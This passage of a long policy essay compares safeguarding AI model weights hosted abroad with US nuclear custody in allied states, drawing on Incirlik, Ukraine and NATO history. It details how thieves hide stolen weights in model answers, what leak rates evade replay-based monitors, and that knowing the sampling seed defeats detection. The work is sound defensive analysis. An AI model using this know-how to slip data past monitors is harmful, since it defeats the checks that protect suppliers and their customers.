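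The chance of catching the thief also depends heavily on the assumption that the supplier has a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing the theft each day. At that rate, the six-month theft would succeed 83 per cent of the time, compared with only 15 per cent if the daily chance were 1 per cent. The model also keeps the daily chance the same however much data the thief moves, which Brown and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification.

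Researchers tried to make weights harder to compress by training a model to avoid regular patterns in its weights, but this raised the thief's cost by only 3 to 10 per cent. They also tested regularly transforming the weights so that pieces taken at different times don't fit together. An informed thief could undo this for a single layer fairly cheaply, but rebuilding a whole model that way seemed much harder.

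### Checking answers for hidden data

Because a supplier can't stop a model from answering, it needs a way to detect answers that carry stolen data. At each step, the model computes how likely each possible next token is, then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Rerunning the same model with the same question and seed should therefore produce almost the same answer. An intruder who hides data in an answer has to change some of its tokens, and comparing the answer with a rerun can reveal those changes.

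Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) built a checking system on this principle in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. A gateway records each question, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server then replays a random sample and compares the results. Checking an existing answer is several times faster than writing a new one, because the server can examine all the answer's tokens at once.

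The comparison is never perfect because tiny rounding differences between machines sometimes change a token. In the researchers' tests, about 2 per cent of tokens could have come out differently. A careful thief can hide data only in that natural variation. For an open model with 30 billion weights, the researchers calculated that the thief could use less than 0.5 per cent of the information in the answers. If 1 terabyte of answers left each day, stealing 1 terabyte of weights would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

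False alarms are a problem for this system. The paper gives a false-positive rate of 1 per cent in one place and 0.01 per cent in another. If these are rates per token, the lower one would flag about one in twenty honest answers of 500 tokens, and the higher one would flag nearly all of them.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr addressed this in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (October 2026). Their monitor first estimates how often honest answers differ from the replay and how large the differences usually are. It then adds up small pieces of evidence across answers and raises an alarm only when the total passes a threshold. They set the threshold to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 per cent, however long the monitor runs, provided that customers' questions and the machines stay much as they were at setup.

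In tests on four open models, the monitor raised the alarm in every trial against an attacker who did not know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and it never flagged honest traffic. The 2025 rule, set to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, gave a false alarm in nearly every run of 250 honest answers and missed this attacker completely. This setting was a harsh test of the rule, because Rinberg and colleagues had let the system's operator decide when to act.

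An attacker who knew the seed did much better. On two of the models, the new monitor caught the faster leaks but usually missed the slowest. On the other two, it almost never caught a leak within 250 answers, because honest answers from those models varied so much. A supplier should therefore keep the seed away from the machine that writes the answers, which requires a separate component to choose the tokens. It should also test how much its own model's honest answers vary before relying on such a monitor.

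Even the undetected leaks carried no more than about 0.05 bits per token, which is a serious obstacle to theft when combined with an egress limit. At 0.03 bits per token, a thief who controlled every answer sent to 330,000 people, each reading ten pages a day, would need about 41 years to leak a 125-gigabyte file. Compressing the text to serve 8 million people under the same cap would cut this to less than two years, because the thief would have many more tokens to hide data in. A supplier worried about this kind of theft should limit tokens as well as bytes.

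Slow leaks are still dangerous for small secrets, as Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out. A 256-bit encryption key would fit in about 13 pages of text at the same rate. If the host already stores the encrypted weights, a thief who got the key out would not need to move the weights. The egress limit therefore protects a foreign site properly only if the supplier also guards the encrypted file, or changes the key often and destroys old copies.

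If the trusted server that replays answers were in the United States, it would be out of the host's reach, but customers' questions and answers would have to go there too, and many foreign banks and ministries want to host a model locally precisely to avoid that. The supplier could instead run the check inside a trusted execution environment at the foreign site and send home only the alarms, but the check would then depend on the same hardware that a host can attack physically.

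### What gets around an egress limit

These studies mostly assume that the thief is working remotely. Brown and colleagues exclude an insider who copies the weights onto a USB drive, and Rinberg and colleagues exclude anyone with unrestricted physical access to the hardware. A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. Someone who carried a full one to the car park in ten minutes would move data at about 27 gigabits per second, far faster than the uncapped connection in the earlier example.

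The methods used for bombs become useful again here, because a drive is an object. A supplier can number the drives in its cage, count them, and treat a missing one as an emergency. It can't count a drive that somebody smuggled in, so it also has to search people. Redwood Research imagines a building with thick walls and one entrance, where guards scan everyone who leaves and maintenance workers enter in groups of five and watch each other. It notes that a scanner might still miss a storage device with no metal in it.

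Hosting abroad adds another difficulty because the host may control the cables. A cap at the outer wall of a data center does not stop the company that runs the building from copying data inside it, so the limit has to apply where the cable leaves the supplier's locked cage. Using several monitoring devices from different manufacturers on that cable, as Redwood Research suggests, would also help prevent one hidden flaw from disabling them all.

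Engineers will want to send out error reports, backups and copies of a crashed machine's memory. Any of these might contain weights, so the supplier would have to resist making exceptions for them. New models only have to be sent in, so a site can do without large outgoing transfers if the supplier plans for it.

An egress limit also does not stop an intruder from running the model on the machines that host it. This could cause great harm, but the supplier can end it by shutting the model down, as long as the supplier discovers the intrusion and still controls the machines.

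### Giving each copy a mark

A forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the numbers that identifies a particular copy, is the nearest thing to a serial number for weights. Brown and colleagues embedded a 128-bit mark in one layer of a model. The mark could record when the supplier made the copy and which data center or server received it. Adding it took about a tenth of a second, and the team could still read it without errors after training the model further.

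If a supplier gave each foreign site a differently marked copy, it could identify which site a stolen model came from when the model turned up later. That would restore some deterrence, since each host would know that the supplier might trace a theft to its territory. The supplier could also concentrate on repairing one site instead of suspecting all of them.

The mark does not alert the supplier to a theft. To check for the mark, the supplier has to obtain the suspect weights and read them, which it can do if the thief publishes the model but probably not if a foreign ministry runs it in secret. The researchers also did not test the mark against someone deliberately trying to remove it. A mark shows where a copy came from but not who took it, so a host could blame a third state's hackers, perhaps truthfully.

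### Learning from a model's answers

A rival can gain much of a model's ability without touching its weights by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. Companies also use distillation legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used it on Claude without permission. They used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with the model.

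In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list and describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. Moonshot, for example, used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. The companies went through cloud providers and a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid who was sending the requests.

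No form of custody prevents someone from copying a model through its answers, because the answers are what the supplier sells. An egress limit would barely slow the copying. If each of the 16 million exchanges had produced a page of text, the total would be about 48 gigabytes, which is less than five days' traffic under a daily cap of 10 gigabytes. The output checks would not detect the copying either, since every answer would be genuine.

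The agencies advise companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find with each other, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, thinks direct campaigns may be simple enough to stop, but that preventing a rival from buying other people's conversations with a model is harder. A local company that hosts a model and stores customers' conversations has records that rivals would pay for, so the supplier's contract should cover them as well as the weights.

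Distillation makes guarding weights less valuable to a supplier, but not pointless. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models usually perform significantly worse than the originals. The rival also needs a model of its own to start from and the computing power to train it, while a thief with the weights has the complete model at once. Distillation is also a weak argument against hosting abroad, since a rival can put the same questions to a model hosted in Virginia. Bombs have no equivalent weakness, because a country can't learn how to build one just by having them stored nearby.

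### How long a stolen model stays valuable

Frontier models lose value quickly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of ability falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, and by a factor of about 40 on mid-range tests. At the 40-fold rate, the price falls by about 12 per cent in 12.5 days and 87 per cent in 200 days. By that measure, the thief in the earlier calculation would get most of the model's value if he could compress it sixteenfold and finish in 12.5 days, but very little if he needed the full 200. Rinberg and colleagues use the same reasoning when they say that a thief who takes months or years to extract a model may end up with one no longer worth having.

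According to researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, China's embrace of open-weight models is narrowing the gap with the United States. A state that will soon be able to download a nearly equal model for free has less reason to risk stealing one now.

But a model can stay dangerous after its price falls. If it can help someone make a biological weapon, it can still do so after a better model comes out. A reckless user with a stolen copy may be able to do as much harm as before, even though the supplier's lead over its rivals has shrunk. Suppliers should therefore keep protecting old models with dangerous abilities, even when they no longer earn much.

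A thief also needs chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* puts the American share of the world's computing power in large AI clusters at about three-quarters and China's at about 15 per cent. This concentration limits how widely a thief can use a stolen model much more than whether he can use it at all. Two terabytes of weights fit on eleven chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, or on fewer if he compresses them. Any serious intelligence service can get that many. One smuggling network that American prosecutors broke up in 2025 had moved at least $160 million worth of restricted NVIDIA chips in about eight months.

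Serving millions of people with a stolen model, or running thousands of copies as research agents, would take far more hardware than running a few copies. Chip controls therefore limit the damage most when the state that stole the model wants to use it on a large scale, and less when it wants a few copies for hacking.

A stolen bomb differs on both points. It needs maintenance, but it would be about as destructive next year as today, and a newer American design would not make it less dangerous. It also doesn't need a data center. A thief who could get past the code lock would need only one bomb and a way to deliver it.

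## Seizure, evacuation and destruction in a crisis

If a host country turns hostile, collapses or comes under attack, the American troops guarding nuclear bombs there can defend them, disable them, blow them up or try to fly them home. None of these is easy. A squadron is too small to hold off an army, and transport aircraft need the host's runway. American officials worried about losing weapons in Turkey in 1962, 1975 and 2016. Russia faced a harder version of this problem in Ukraine, where the Soviet Union had left thousands of warheads.

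A company can destroy model weights hosted abroad more easily than a military can destroy nuclear weapons. It can erase the key to the encrypted weights in moments, and it loses little because it has another copy of the weights at home. But this protects the model only if the host hasn't already made a readable copy.

### The Jupiter missiles in October 1962

American worries about Turkey went back to 1960, when army officers overthrew the government. Later that year, staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy told the State Department that General Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, had twice nearly ordered all the nuclear weapons out of Turkey. They feared that coup leaders might seize a poorly guarded weapon and use it to threaten their rivals. Norstad denied this and said that officers had only made a routine check that the evacuation plans were up to date.

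The Jupiter missiles arrived in Turkey after the coup. Turkey owned the missiles and the United States owned the warheads, an arrangement the historian Barton Bernstein calls cumbersome. Henry Owen, a State Department planner, had warned in 1959 that Washington could not easily recall the missiles if an irresponsible government took power.

In October 1962 President Kennedy was more worried about a launch by mistake. He thought the Soviet Union might attack a Jupiter base in reprisal for American action against Cuba, and that the crews might take this for the start of a general war. On 20 October he told Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, to have the Joint Chiefs of Staff send the Americans at the bases new orders not to fire without his personal authorisation, even if attacked.

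According to History News Network's *The President Makes Certain that His Orders Have Been Carried Out*, when Kennedy checked two days later, Nitze answered that the Chiefs already had such instructions in force and thought a new message would compromise them. Nitze added that, according to the Chiefs, a Soviet nuclear attack on NATO required immediate execution of the European Defense Plan. Kennedy asked what that was, Nitze told him it was nuclear war, and Kennedy insisted on the new order.

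Within an hour General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sent the order to NATO's commander. If the bases came under attack, nuclear or otherwise, the American custodians were to "destroy or make inoperable the weapons if any attempt is made to fire them".

Taylor's order went further than the Chiefs' 1961 rules, which had spoken only of keeping weapons from an enemy. It covered anyone who tried to fire them, including the host's crews. Carrying it out would still have depended on a small number of Americans surrounded by the host's troops. They had no code locks as a backup, since Lemnitzer and his staff had reported in September that the installation schedule was still with the defense secretary for review.

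Removing the Jupiter missiles from Turkey and Italy took months, even though there was no fighting. According to the National Security Archive, Robert Kennedy promised the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would leave in "four or five months", and those in Italy had to be removed too, to make the deal less obvious. Both hosts saw the missiles as a symbol of the American commitment to defend them, so Washington had to persuade them to agree. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Message 8569 to USCINCEUR* (1963) set 1 April as the date for taking the missiles out of service, which the Joint Chiefs expected Italy to meet more easily than Turkey.

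### Greece and Turkey in 1974 and 1975

In July 1974 the military government of Greece staged a coup in Cyprus, and Turkey invaded the island. Both countries hosted American nuclear weapons. Time's *Big Troubles over a Small Island* reported that they rushed troops to their common border and ordered general mobilisation. The Greek government then collapsed. The OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, says that successive defense secretaries had disregarded concerns about both governments' domestic policies because the countries were strategically valuable, and that the crisis made the consequences clear.

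Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, assured the British foreign secretary by telephone that the weapons in both countries "had been secured". He could have meant anything from locking them in bunkers to moving them out. Many of the shorter-range weapons had no permissive action links (PALs), so their safety must have depended mainly on the guards.

The following year, Congress stopped military aid to Turkey because Turkey had used American arms in Cyprus. Turkey responded by closing American installations, except for the air bases at Incirlik and Izmir. In a conversation with President Ford and Defense Secretary James Schlesinger on 9 August 1975, published by the National Security Archive, General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that during the takeover "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas", apparently meaning the nuclear storage sites.

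Under the standing orders, an American officer in charge of a site who could not reach anyone outside had the discretion to open fire. Brown was uneasy about this and wanted to remove that discretion except when intruders were plainly carrying out a raid. The rule made sense against a Soviet commando unit, but if the intruders were allied soldiers who had perhaps taken a wrong turn, it could have started the fight the Americans were least able to win.

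Defense Secretary Schlesinger wanted to avoid a "nasty incident". He suggested telling the Turkish government that there had been some mistake and then getting the weapons out. So even he expected to need the host's cooperation and a polite pretext. Brown thought the Turks had behaved very responsibly so far, and Turkey made no move against the weapons.

### Incirlik in July 2016

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow the government. American aircraft from Incirlik were over Syria and Iraq when the base's control tower lost power. A Turkish tanker had just taken off from the base to refuel the F-16s that would bomb the parliament in Ankara. *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (2016) reports that the Turkish base commander then walked across the tarmac to beg the Americans for asylum. They refused, and Turkish authorities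 later arrested him.

About 50 American bombs were in vaults at Incirlik air base, according to unofficial reports cited in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey* (Woolf, 2016), a briefing for Congress. The base went without outside power for nearly a week according to Woolf, about six days according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Power Back at Incirlik, Life Returns to Normal*, and eight days according to the Air Force's own account, *39th CS keeps comm channels open* (Rumbaugh, 2016). Backup generators let the Americans resume flying, and a communications squadron worked to keep the telephones and networks running.

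There is no sign that anyone tried to seize the bombs, but the events must have put their guards in a very awkward position. Turkey was responsible for the outer defences, and its commander on the base had fallen under suspicion of treason. The legitimate government had cut off the base's mains electricity. An American officer would have had to find out which side the Turkish troops outside the fence were on, and their orders might have changed within the hour.

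Woolf reports that most experts thought the bombs secure because the vaults and locks are meant to delay an intruder while friendly forces regain control. Some thought that a determined group with inside help might get into a vault and eventually defeat a PAL, but it would have had to do so while American and NATO forces used every means, including deadly force, to recover the bomb. This argument is less reassuring if the Turkish state itself, rather than a group of plotters, wanted the bombs, because the forces recovering them would then have had to invade a NATO member.

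### Flying bombs out, disabling them and blowing them up

Evacuating the bombs from Incirlik in July 2016 would have been hard. They are heavy and about 12 feet long, and crews need special equipment to move them. The transport aircraft would have had to cross Turkish airspace, land with the help of a Turkish control tower and take off from a runway that one parked truck could block. American officials had evacuation plans and reviewed them again in 2019, but Woolf points out that moving the bombs to another NATO country would require that government's approval.

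An evacuation would also be hard to hide. Amateur observers noticed the transport flights to Lakenheath in 2025, and a host's air traffic controllers would notice much more. The host would learn that the United States no longer trusted it, just when the United States badly needed its goodwill. The bombs are probably most exposed when they are out of the vaults and waiting to be loaded. These are reasons to leave early, but leaving early over a false alarm would needlessly insult an ally, so officials are likely to wait.

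Disabling a bomb is much faster than flying it out. With command disablement, the troops give a command that makes the weapon destroy parts it needs to detonate, and people outside the shelter may see little. But someone loyal has to be there to give the command, NATO can't use the bomb until a factory in the United States has rebuilt it, and anyone who seizes it still gets the nuclear material.

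Blowing up the bomb stops a captor from using it, but the explosion can spread plutonium over the surroundings. In the 1966 bomber accident over Spain, the conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off on impact and contaminated nearby farmland. A custodian who did this on purpose at an ally's air base would seriously harm the host and his own unit. The 1962 order to "destroy or make inoperable" allowed him to disable the bomb instead, which would presumably have been enough in most cases.

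All of these measures need Americans at the site. If the host holds the weapons and no friendly forces are coming, the locks on the weapons are the only safeguard left.

### Ukraine and the Soviet weapons

When the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, Ukraine had more than 4,500 nuclear weapons on its territory, the third-largest arsenal in the world. In *The Disintegration of the USSR*, Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues (2025) discuss with the scholar Mariana Budjeryn who controlled these weapons, a subject on which her history of the episode had left some points open. Budjeryn had written that Moscow stayed in charge of three central warhead storage sites. Steven Pifer, one of the American negotiators, objected that Ukrainian personnel had run them, and Budjeryn agreed after reading a Ukrainian general's memoir.

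Ukraine had the warheads, but Moscow kept the power to launch them. Only the Russian president had the briefcase that could authorise a strike, and using it required a physical key and a six-digit code.

Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, wanted at least to be able to prevent a launch from his country. According to Budjeryn (2022), the head of a firm that designed missile guidance systems told Ukraine's leaders in April 1992 that they could not add a "blocking button" without Russia's consent. Kravchuk settled for a spoken code, which he shared with the general who commanded the missile army in Ukraine. The general was not supposed to carry out a launch order from Moscow without it. Nothing physical enforced this dual-key arrangement, so it worked only if the general chose to obey Kravchuk. The top missile commanders did not swear loyalty to Ukraine until early 1994.

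Russia worried most about the smaller, tactical weapons, and these left Ukraine first. Budjeryn believed that all of them had PALs, but Sinovets cites a Russian general who said that Russia's own forces were not fully equipped with PALs until 1993. If that is right, a local commander might have been able to use one of the weapons. Kravchuk suspended the transfers to Russia in February 1992, and Russian officials threatened that the remaining weapons "may be destroyed at their current locations". The transfers were complete by that summer's deadline.

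Accounts differ on how the removals restarted. Budjeryn writes that Kravchuk and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, first agreed on a way to verify that Russia was dismantling the warheads. Sinovets, drawing on Budjeryn's later book, says that a Ukrainian defence ministry still under heavy Russian influence resumed the removals without civilian leaders' consent. An officer told RFE/RL that some local officials objected, but that parts of the military still answered to Moscow. In those months, the military's habit of obeying Moscow probably protected Russia's control as much as any device did.

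About 1,900 strategic warheads remained in Ukraine, on long-range missiles and in storage for bombers. Estimates differed on how long the controls could have kept Ukraine from using them. Blair (1993), in *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash*, thought that if Ukraine seized the missiles intact, it might bypass the Russian locks quickly. The one major hurdle would then be programming new targets, and the whole job might take several months if Russia did not intervene. Bellamy (1993), in *Ukraine to use missiles for bargaining*, collected longer estimates. Russian officers quoted by Time magazine were referring to the codes themselves, which they said Ukraine was making every effort to break. *Ukraine's nukeless fate*, a later Euromaidan Press article, relies on unnamed Western analysts.

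| Whose estimate | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Blair | Getting round the locks and retargeting the missiles | Several months |
| Russian sources in Bellamy | Retargeting the missiles | 8 to 12 months |
| Other experts in Bellamy | Retargeting the missiles | Up to 18 months |
| Russian officers in Time | Deciphering the codes | 6 to 12 months |
| Western analysts in Euromaidan Press | Breaking the codes and taking full control | 12 to 18 months |

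Most of these figures don't measure the strength of the locks, though people often quote them as if they did. Blair thought the locks were the easy part, while the Russian officers seem to have thought that getting past the codes alone would take up to a year. The officers also had a reason to sound alarmed, since Moscow wanted Western help getting the warheads back.

A second dispute is whether breaking the locks would have given Ukraine a useful weapon. Ukrainian factories had built the guidance systems, which made retargeting plausible. But according to the analysis that Bellamy cites, one of the two missile types had a minimum range of about 3,000 kilometres, so it could not have hit Moscow. In a Russian memorandum, *About Strategic Nuclear Missiles and Other Weapons in Ukraine*, Kataev (1994) put the working life of a warhead at about 12 years, partly because the tritium in it decays.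 Some of the warheads were already close to that limit, and Ukraine had no plant to service them. Kataev recommended that Russia stop asking for the warheads, predicting that Ukraine would soon beg Russia to take them and pay it to do so.

The Belfer Center rates Ukraine's abilities more highly, saying it had the scientific and technical capacity to develop what it was missing in a relatively short time. In her exchange with Pifer and colleagues, Budjeryn also says that Ukraine had the knowledge, but stresses that it lacked the money and had no plant for enriching uranium or separating plutonium.

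On any of these estimates, Ukraine could have broken the controls before diplomacy succeeded. Ukraine, Russia and the United States reached their agreement in January 1994, 25 months after the Soviet collapse, and the last warheads left in mid-1996. The locks held because Ukraine never seriously tried to break them, despite what the Russian officers told *Time*. Its government said in December 1992 that it had deliberately refrained from seeking control of the explosive devices. It wanted recognition, compensation and security promises, and having the warheads was enough to bargain for those.

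### The order of events in a data center seizure

Suppose that an American supplier runs a model on its own servers abroad, keeps the key server in the United States, and comes to suspect that the host government is about to take the building. Four things would then happen, ideally in this order:

1. The supplier gets a warning. It might come from an intelligence agency, from staff who see police gathering outside, or from a machine that reports an open cage door.
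2. The supplier stops releasing keys. From then on no server can start the model, though copies that are already running carry on. Customers notice nothing until a machine has to restart.
3. The supplier orders the running servers to overwrite the weights in their memory and switch off. The service ends.
4. The host takes the building and the chips. The drives still hold the weights, but only in encrypted form.

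In the third step, a current AI chip could overwrite 192 gigabytes of its own memory in well under a second, since it can write several terabytes a second. Overwriting matters because memory chips keep their contents briefly after the power goes off, and for longer if someone chills them.

If the weights are encrypted, destroying the 256-bit key makes the whole file unreadable, so nobody has to wipe the drives. Wiping would be much slower, since overwriting 2 terabytes of weights at 500 megabytes a second would take over an hour. The supplier should destroy every copy of that key, including any stored at the site, and encrypt its master copy of the weights under a new key before sending the model anywhere else.

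The second step costs almost nothing, the host can't see it, and bomb custodians have no equivalent. A supplier could take it on a vague rumour and reverse it the next morning. Even the third step costs little by nuclear standards, so a supplier could take it when the risk of seizure is too low for any commander to disable fifty bombs. If an outage costs $2 million a day and losing the model would cost $2 billion, a day's shutdown is worthwhile whenever the chance of a seizure that day is above one in a thousand.

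The supplier must use this power carefully, however, because customers who lose the service three times in a year over rumours will look for another one. Anything that exists only at the foreign site, such as a version of the model trained on a ministry's files, is also lost with the key, so there has to be a backup somewhere the host and the supplier both accept.

The chips stay behind. A site with 100,000 chips at $30,000 each contains $3 billion of hardware, which would take longer to evacuate than bombs. The host could use the chips to run any open-weight model. In many deals a local company owns the chips anyway, so the supplier should plan to save only the model.

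### When the host strikes first or has already copied the weights

A host that had planned the seizure carefully would give no warning. Its soldiers would cut the network cable before anyone in Virginia could send a command, lead the staff away from the machines, and keep the power on so that the decrypted weights stayed in memory. If the supplier had built in a permission that expires after 24 hours, the soldiers would have up to 24 hours to extract the weights.

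The machines therefore need to be able to erase the weights without instructions from home. The cage could trigger the erasure when somebody forces the door, and a server could do so after losing contact with the key server for, say, ten minutes. Brown's officer at the storage site in 1975 had a similar rule, under which losing contact gave him the authority to shoot. He might have killed allied soldiers by mistake, whereas a mistaken erasure is easy to reverse with a new key and a restart.

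A rule triggered by ten minutes without contact would go off fairly often. The week without mains power at Incirlik might well have triggered it, although nobody tried to take the bombs. A ship's anchor damaging an undersea cable might also trigger it. A one-hour limit would prevent many of these false alarms, but it would give soldiers seizing the site an extra 50 minutes. When Kennedy argued with the Chiefs, they believed their standing orders already covered the case, but he thought that people under attack might read them differently. A supplier should therefore settle in advance exactly what its staff and machines do when they lose contact, and rehearse it.

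Even so, a surprise seizure may be harder than it sounds. Fitting a device like those used in the 2025 memory attacks would normally mean switching the machine off, which clears the weights, and restarting it, which requires the key. Soldiers who arrived with such a device could therefore be too late to extract the weights with it.

By the same reasoning, a host that prepares in secret is more dangerous than one that seizes the servers by force. Its technicians could fit the device during an ordinary repair, months before any crisis, and let the supplier's own key server unlock the model for them. Erasing the key afterwards would not make their copy unreadable. The supplier would complete all four steps on time, with every server reporting success, and have no way to tell that the host government already had a copy.

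Ukraine is a useful comparison for a host that holds only the encrypted file. Its engineers might have needed about a year to get round the controls on the missiles, and the warheads were ageing. Nobody can guess a 256-bit key, even in a million years. But the file doesn't decay or need servicing, so the host can keep it in case the key leaks or the host learns to extract it from seized chips. A supplier that has lost encrypted weights therefore has to keep guarding the old key, or be certain that it destroyed every copy.

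### Destruction and capture

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Gulf. Such an attack can stop a service for days or ruin the machines, but it doesn't give the attacker the model's weights. The supplier still has its copy at home and can run the model elsewhere if it has the chips. A seizure may leave the machines undamaged but permanently end the model's secrecy.

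More sites protect against destruction, but each one is another place where somebody could capture the weights. Suppose each site has a 5 per cent chance of destruction in a year and a 1 per cent chance of capture. If the supplier has three independent sites instead of one, the chance that attacks destroy them all and end its foreign service falls to about 0.01 per cent, but the chance that somebody captures at least one and obtains the weights rises to about 3 per cent.

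In the March strikes, drones hit three facilities in one day, so backup sites in the same region may all fail together. The supplier would then have accepted a greater risk of capture for very little benefit. A backup on another continent is safer. The supplier can also keep the weights there encrypted and release the key only when the main site goes down, so that a thief who breaks in before then can't read them.

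An outside attack can also make theft easier. After a strike, the cage walls may be down, the staff gone, and unvetted firefighters and repair crews working within reach of the drives. The order of October 1962 addressed a similar danger by telling custodians to prevent unauthorised use even during an attack on the base. Encrypting a data center's drives in advance removes most of this risk, but the supplier should still count them afterwards.

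In the first minutes, a supplier in Virginia would be unable to tell a drone strike, in which the host is also a victim, from a seizure by the host. In either case the power fails, the connection drops and nobody answers the telephone. Erasing the weights on the surviving servers after a drone strike interrupts the service just when hospitals and emergency services may need it most, but waiting for a clear picture during a seizure may let the host take the model. The supplier can let the servers erase themselves in both cases, provided that it has spare capacity elsewhere to serve the customers and can restart the site quickly once it knows who is in the building.

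## What the host country gains and what it gives up

A country that hosts American nuclear bombs helps guard weapons that it can't use alone and that an enemy might attack. It also goes without nuclear weapons of its own. In return, it gets American protection, a seat in the group where NATO discusses nuclear plans, and joint training for its air force.

A country that hosts American model weights gets a service that its banks, hospitals and ministries can use every day, but no treaty guarantees that it will continue. In June 2026 the US government barred all foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, and nobody could use either model normally for over two weeks. Allies had no standing forum in which to object. They could turn to other models, while countries that host nuclear weapons mostly have no alternative to them.

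### Protection, and what it costs

NATO's members have promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. American bombs and troops on a host's territory make the American promise easier to believe, since an attack on the base would involve the United States from the start. *Towards a French nuclear umbrella?* (Bardio, 2025), a study of whether France could take over the American role, cites research suggesting that forward-based weapons add little to deterrence and mainly reassure allies and hold the alliance together.

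The host accepts several burdens in return for this reassurance. It buys aircraft that can carry the bombs, now usually American F-35s. It gives up having a nuclear arsenal of its own, a promise that the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes binding. It also becomes a target. Majnemer points out in *A Nuclear Veto?* that an enemy might strike a host's bases to stop or avenge an American attack that the host had opposed.

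A host can fear American action as well as inaction. Majnemer cites political scientist Lauren Sukin's study of South Korean opinion, which found that people with more faith in America's promise to defend South Korea with nuclear weapons could be more likely to want a South Korean bomb. Sukin argues that a believable promise also makes an unwanted nuclear war easier to imagine.

### How much influence consultation gave

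NATO set up the Nuclear Planning Group in December 1966, after a plan for a jointly controlled nuclear force had failed. The American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, offered allies information and a part in planning instead of a share in the weapons. Defense ministers meet in the group, and officials prepare their decisions. At first only the United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy had permanent seats, and other members took turns until 1979.

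On paper, the power of NATO's Nuclear Planning Group over the use of the bombs has grown. In 1968 NATO agreed to give "special weight" to the views of the host and of the country providing the aircraft or missiles, but did not give them a formal veto. By 2022 NATO formally required the group's approval before the bombs could be used.

Majnemer doubts that this approval would bind the United States in practice. A few allies that host no bombs, including Poland and Denmark, would support a nuclear mission with refuelling, reconnaissance and attacks on air defences. They could refuse, but American forces could do the same work. Countries that host bombs can obstruct a mission more, as the discussion of dual keys showed, but mainly where their own crews would fly.

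Some hosts privately negotiated more control over the weapons' use. In 1962 Italy got the United States to agree that the two governments would decide together whether to use weapons stored in Italy. Canada's prime minister, Lester Pearson, had told voters that "a Canadian finger would be on the safety catch", and in 1963 he secured joint authorisation over his own military's objections. But a 1965 document let the commander of North American air defence skip Canadian approval in emergencies such as a Soviet attack on North America or a NATO ally, and these emergencies included most of the situations in which anyone would have fired the weapons.

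There is better evidence of allied influence over where the bombs are kept than over their use. Many Germans, Belgians and Dutch have opposed hosting the bombs since the Cold War ended, but their governments kept them, partly in deference to Poland and the Baltic states, which wanted them to stay. Nobody knows how much influence allies would have over a decision to use the bombs, because NATO has never had to make one and most of the agreements are still secret.

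A stronger veto would also make the weapons less frightening to an enemy. If each of the 30 other governments in the group independently had a 95 per cent chance of approving a strike, the chance that all would agree would be about 21 per cent. Governments influence each other, so the real figure would probably be higher, but Majnemer thinks consensus would be hard to reach even after a Russian nuclear strike. In one survey, most German and Dutch respondents opposed nuclear use even then.

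Allies have always had to wonder whether an American president would risk American cities to protect European ones. Majnemer argues that President Trump has deepened the doubt by suggesting that help should depend on an ally's defence spending, and cites 2025 polls showing a steep fall in trust. An ally that no longer trusts Washington has little reason to believe that the United States would use the bombs when needed or consult the ally first.

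### The French alternative

France is the only country in the European Union with nuclear weapons. Bardio considers whether it could replace the United States in countries such as Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands, and concludes that a French dual-key system is technically feasible but faces large political obstacles.

France has about 290 warheads, nearly all of them deployed or ready at short notice. Stationing any in Germany would therefore leave fewer for France's present missions, and matching the 100 or so American bombs would take more than a third of the total. Bardio thinks France would have to build more, and notes that it had about 550 between 1984 and 1991. He mentions an increase of more than 250, but by his own count of American bombs, a much smaller increase would be enough.

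The hosts' aircraft are also incompatible with French nuclear weapons. They are fitted for the American B61 bomb, which requires the pilot to fly over the target, while French Rafale fighters carry a nuclear missile with a range of about 500 kilometres. The hosts would have to buy Rafales or adapt their own jets to the French missile, or France would have to design a new bomb. The first two options mean sharing the technology of France's only air-launched nuclear weapon, which the French analyst Héloïse Fayet considers highly improbable.

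French nuclear policy would also have to change. The president alone decides whether to use the weapons, and France reserves the right to fire a single nuclear "final warning", which a host might not want launched from its soil. French exercises have rarely included allies, though an Italian tanker aircraft once took part. Since France is outside the Nuclear Planning Group, the partners would need a new forum for consultation. The European Union is one option, but Bardio expects resistance from members such as Austria and Ireland, which have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

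France built its own bomb because it did not believe the United States would use American weapons to defend it. Estonia could reasonably have the same doubt about France. Under a French system, the guarantor would be closer to the host countries, but they would still depend on a foreign president. Bardio thinks a common European authority would be more credible, though no such authority exists and France has always treated its arsenal as a matter of national sovereignty.

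### What a host of model weights gets

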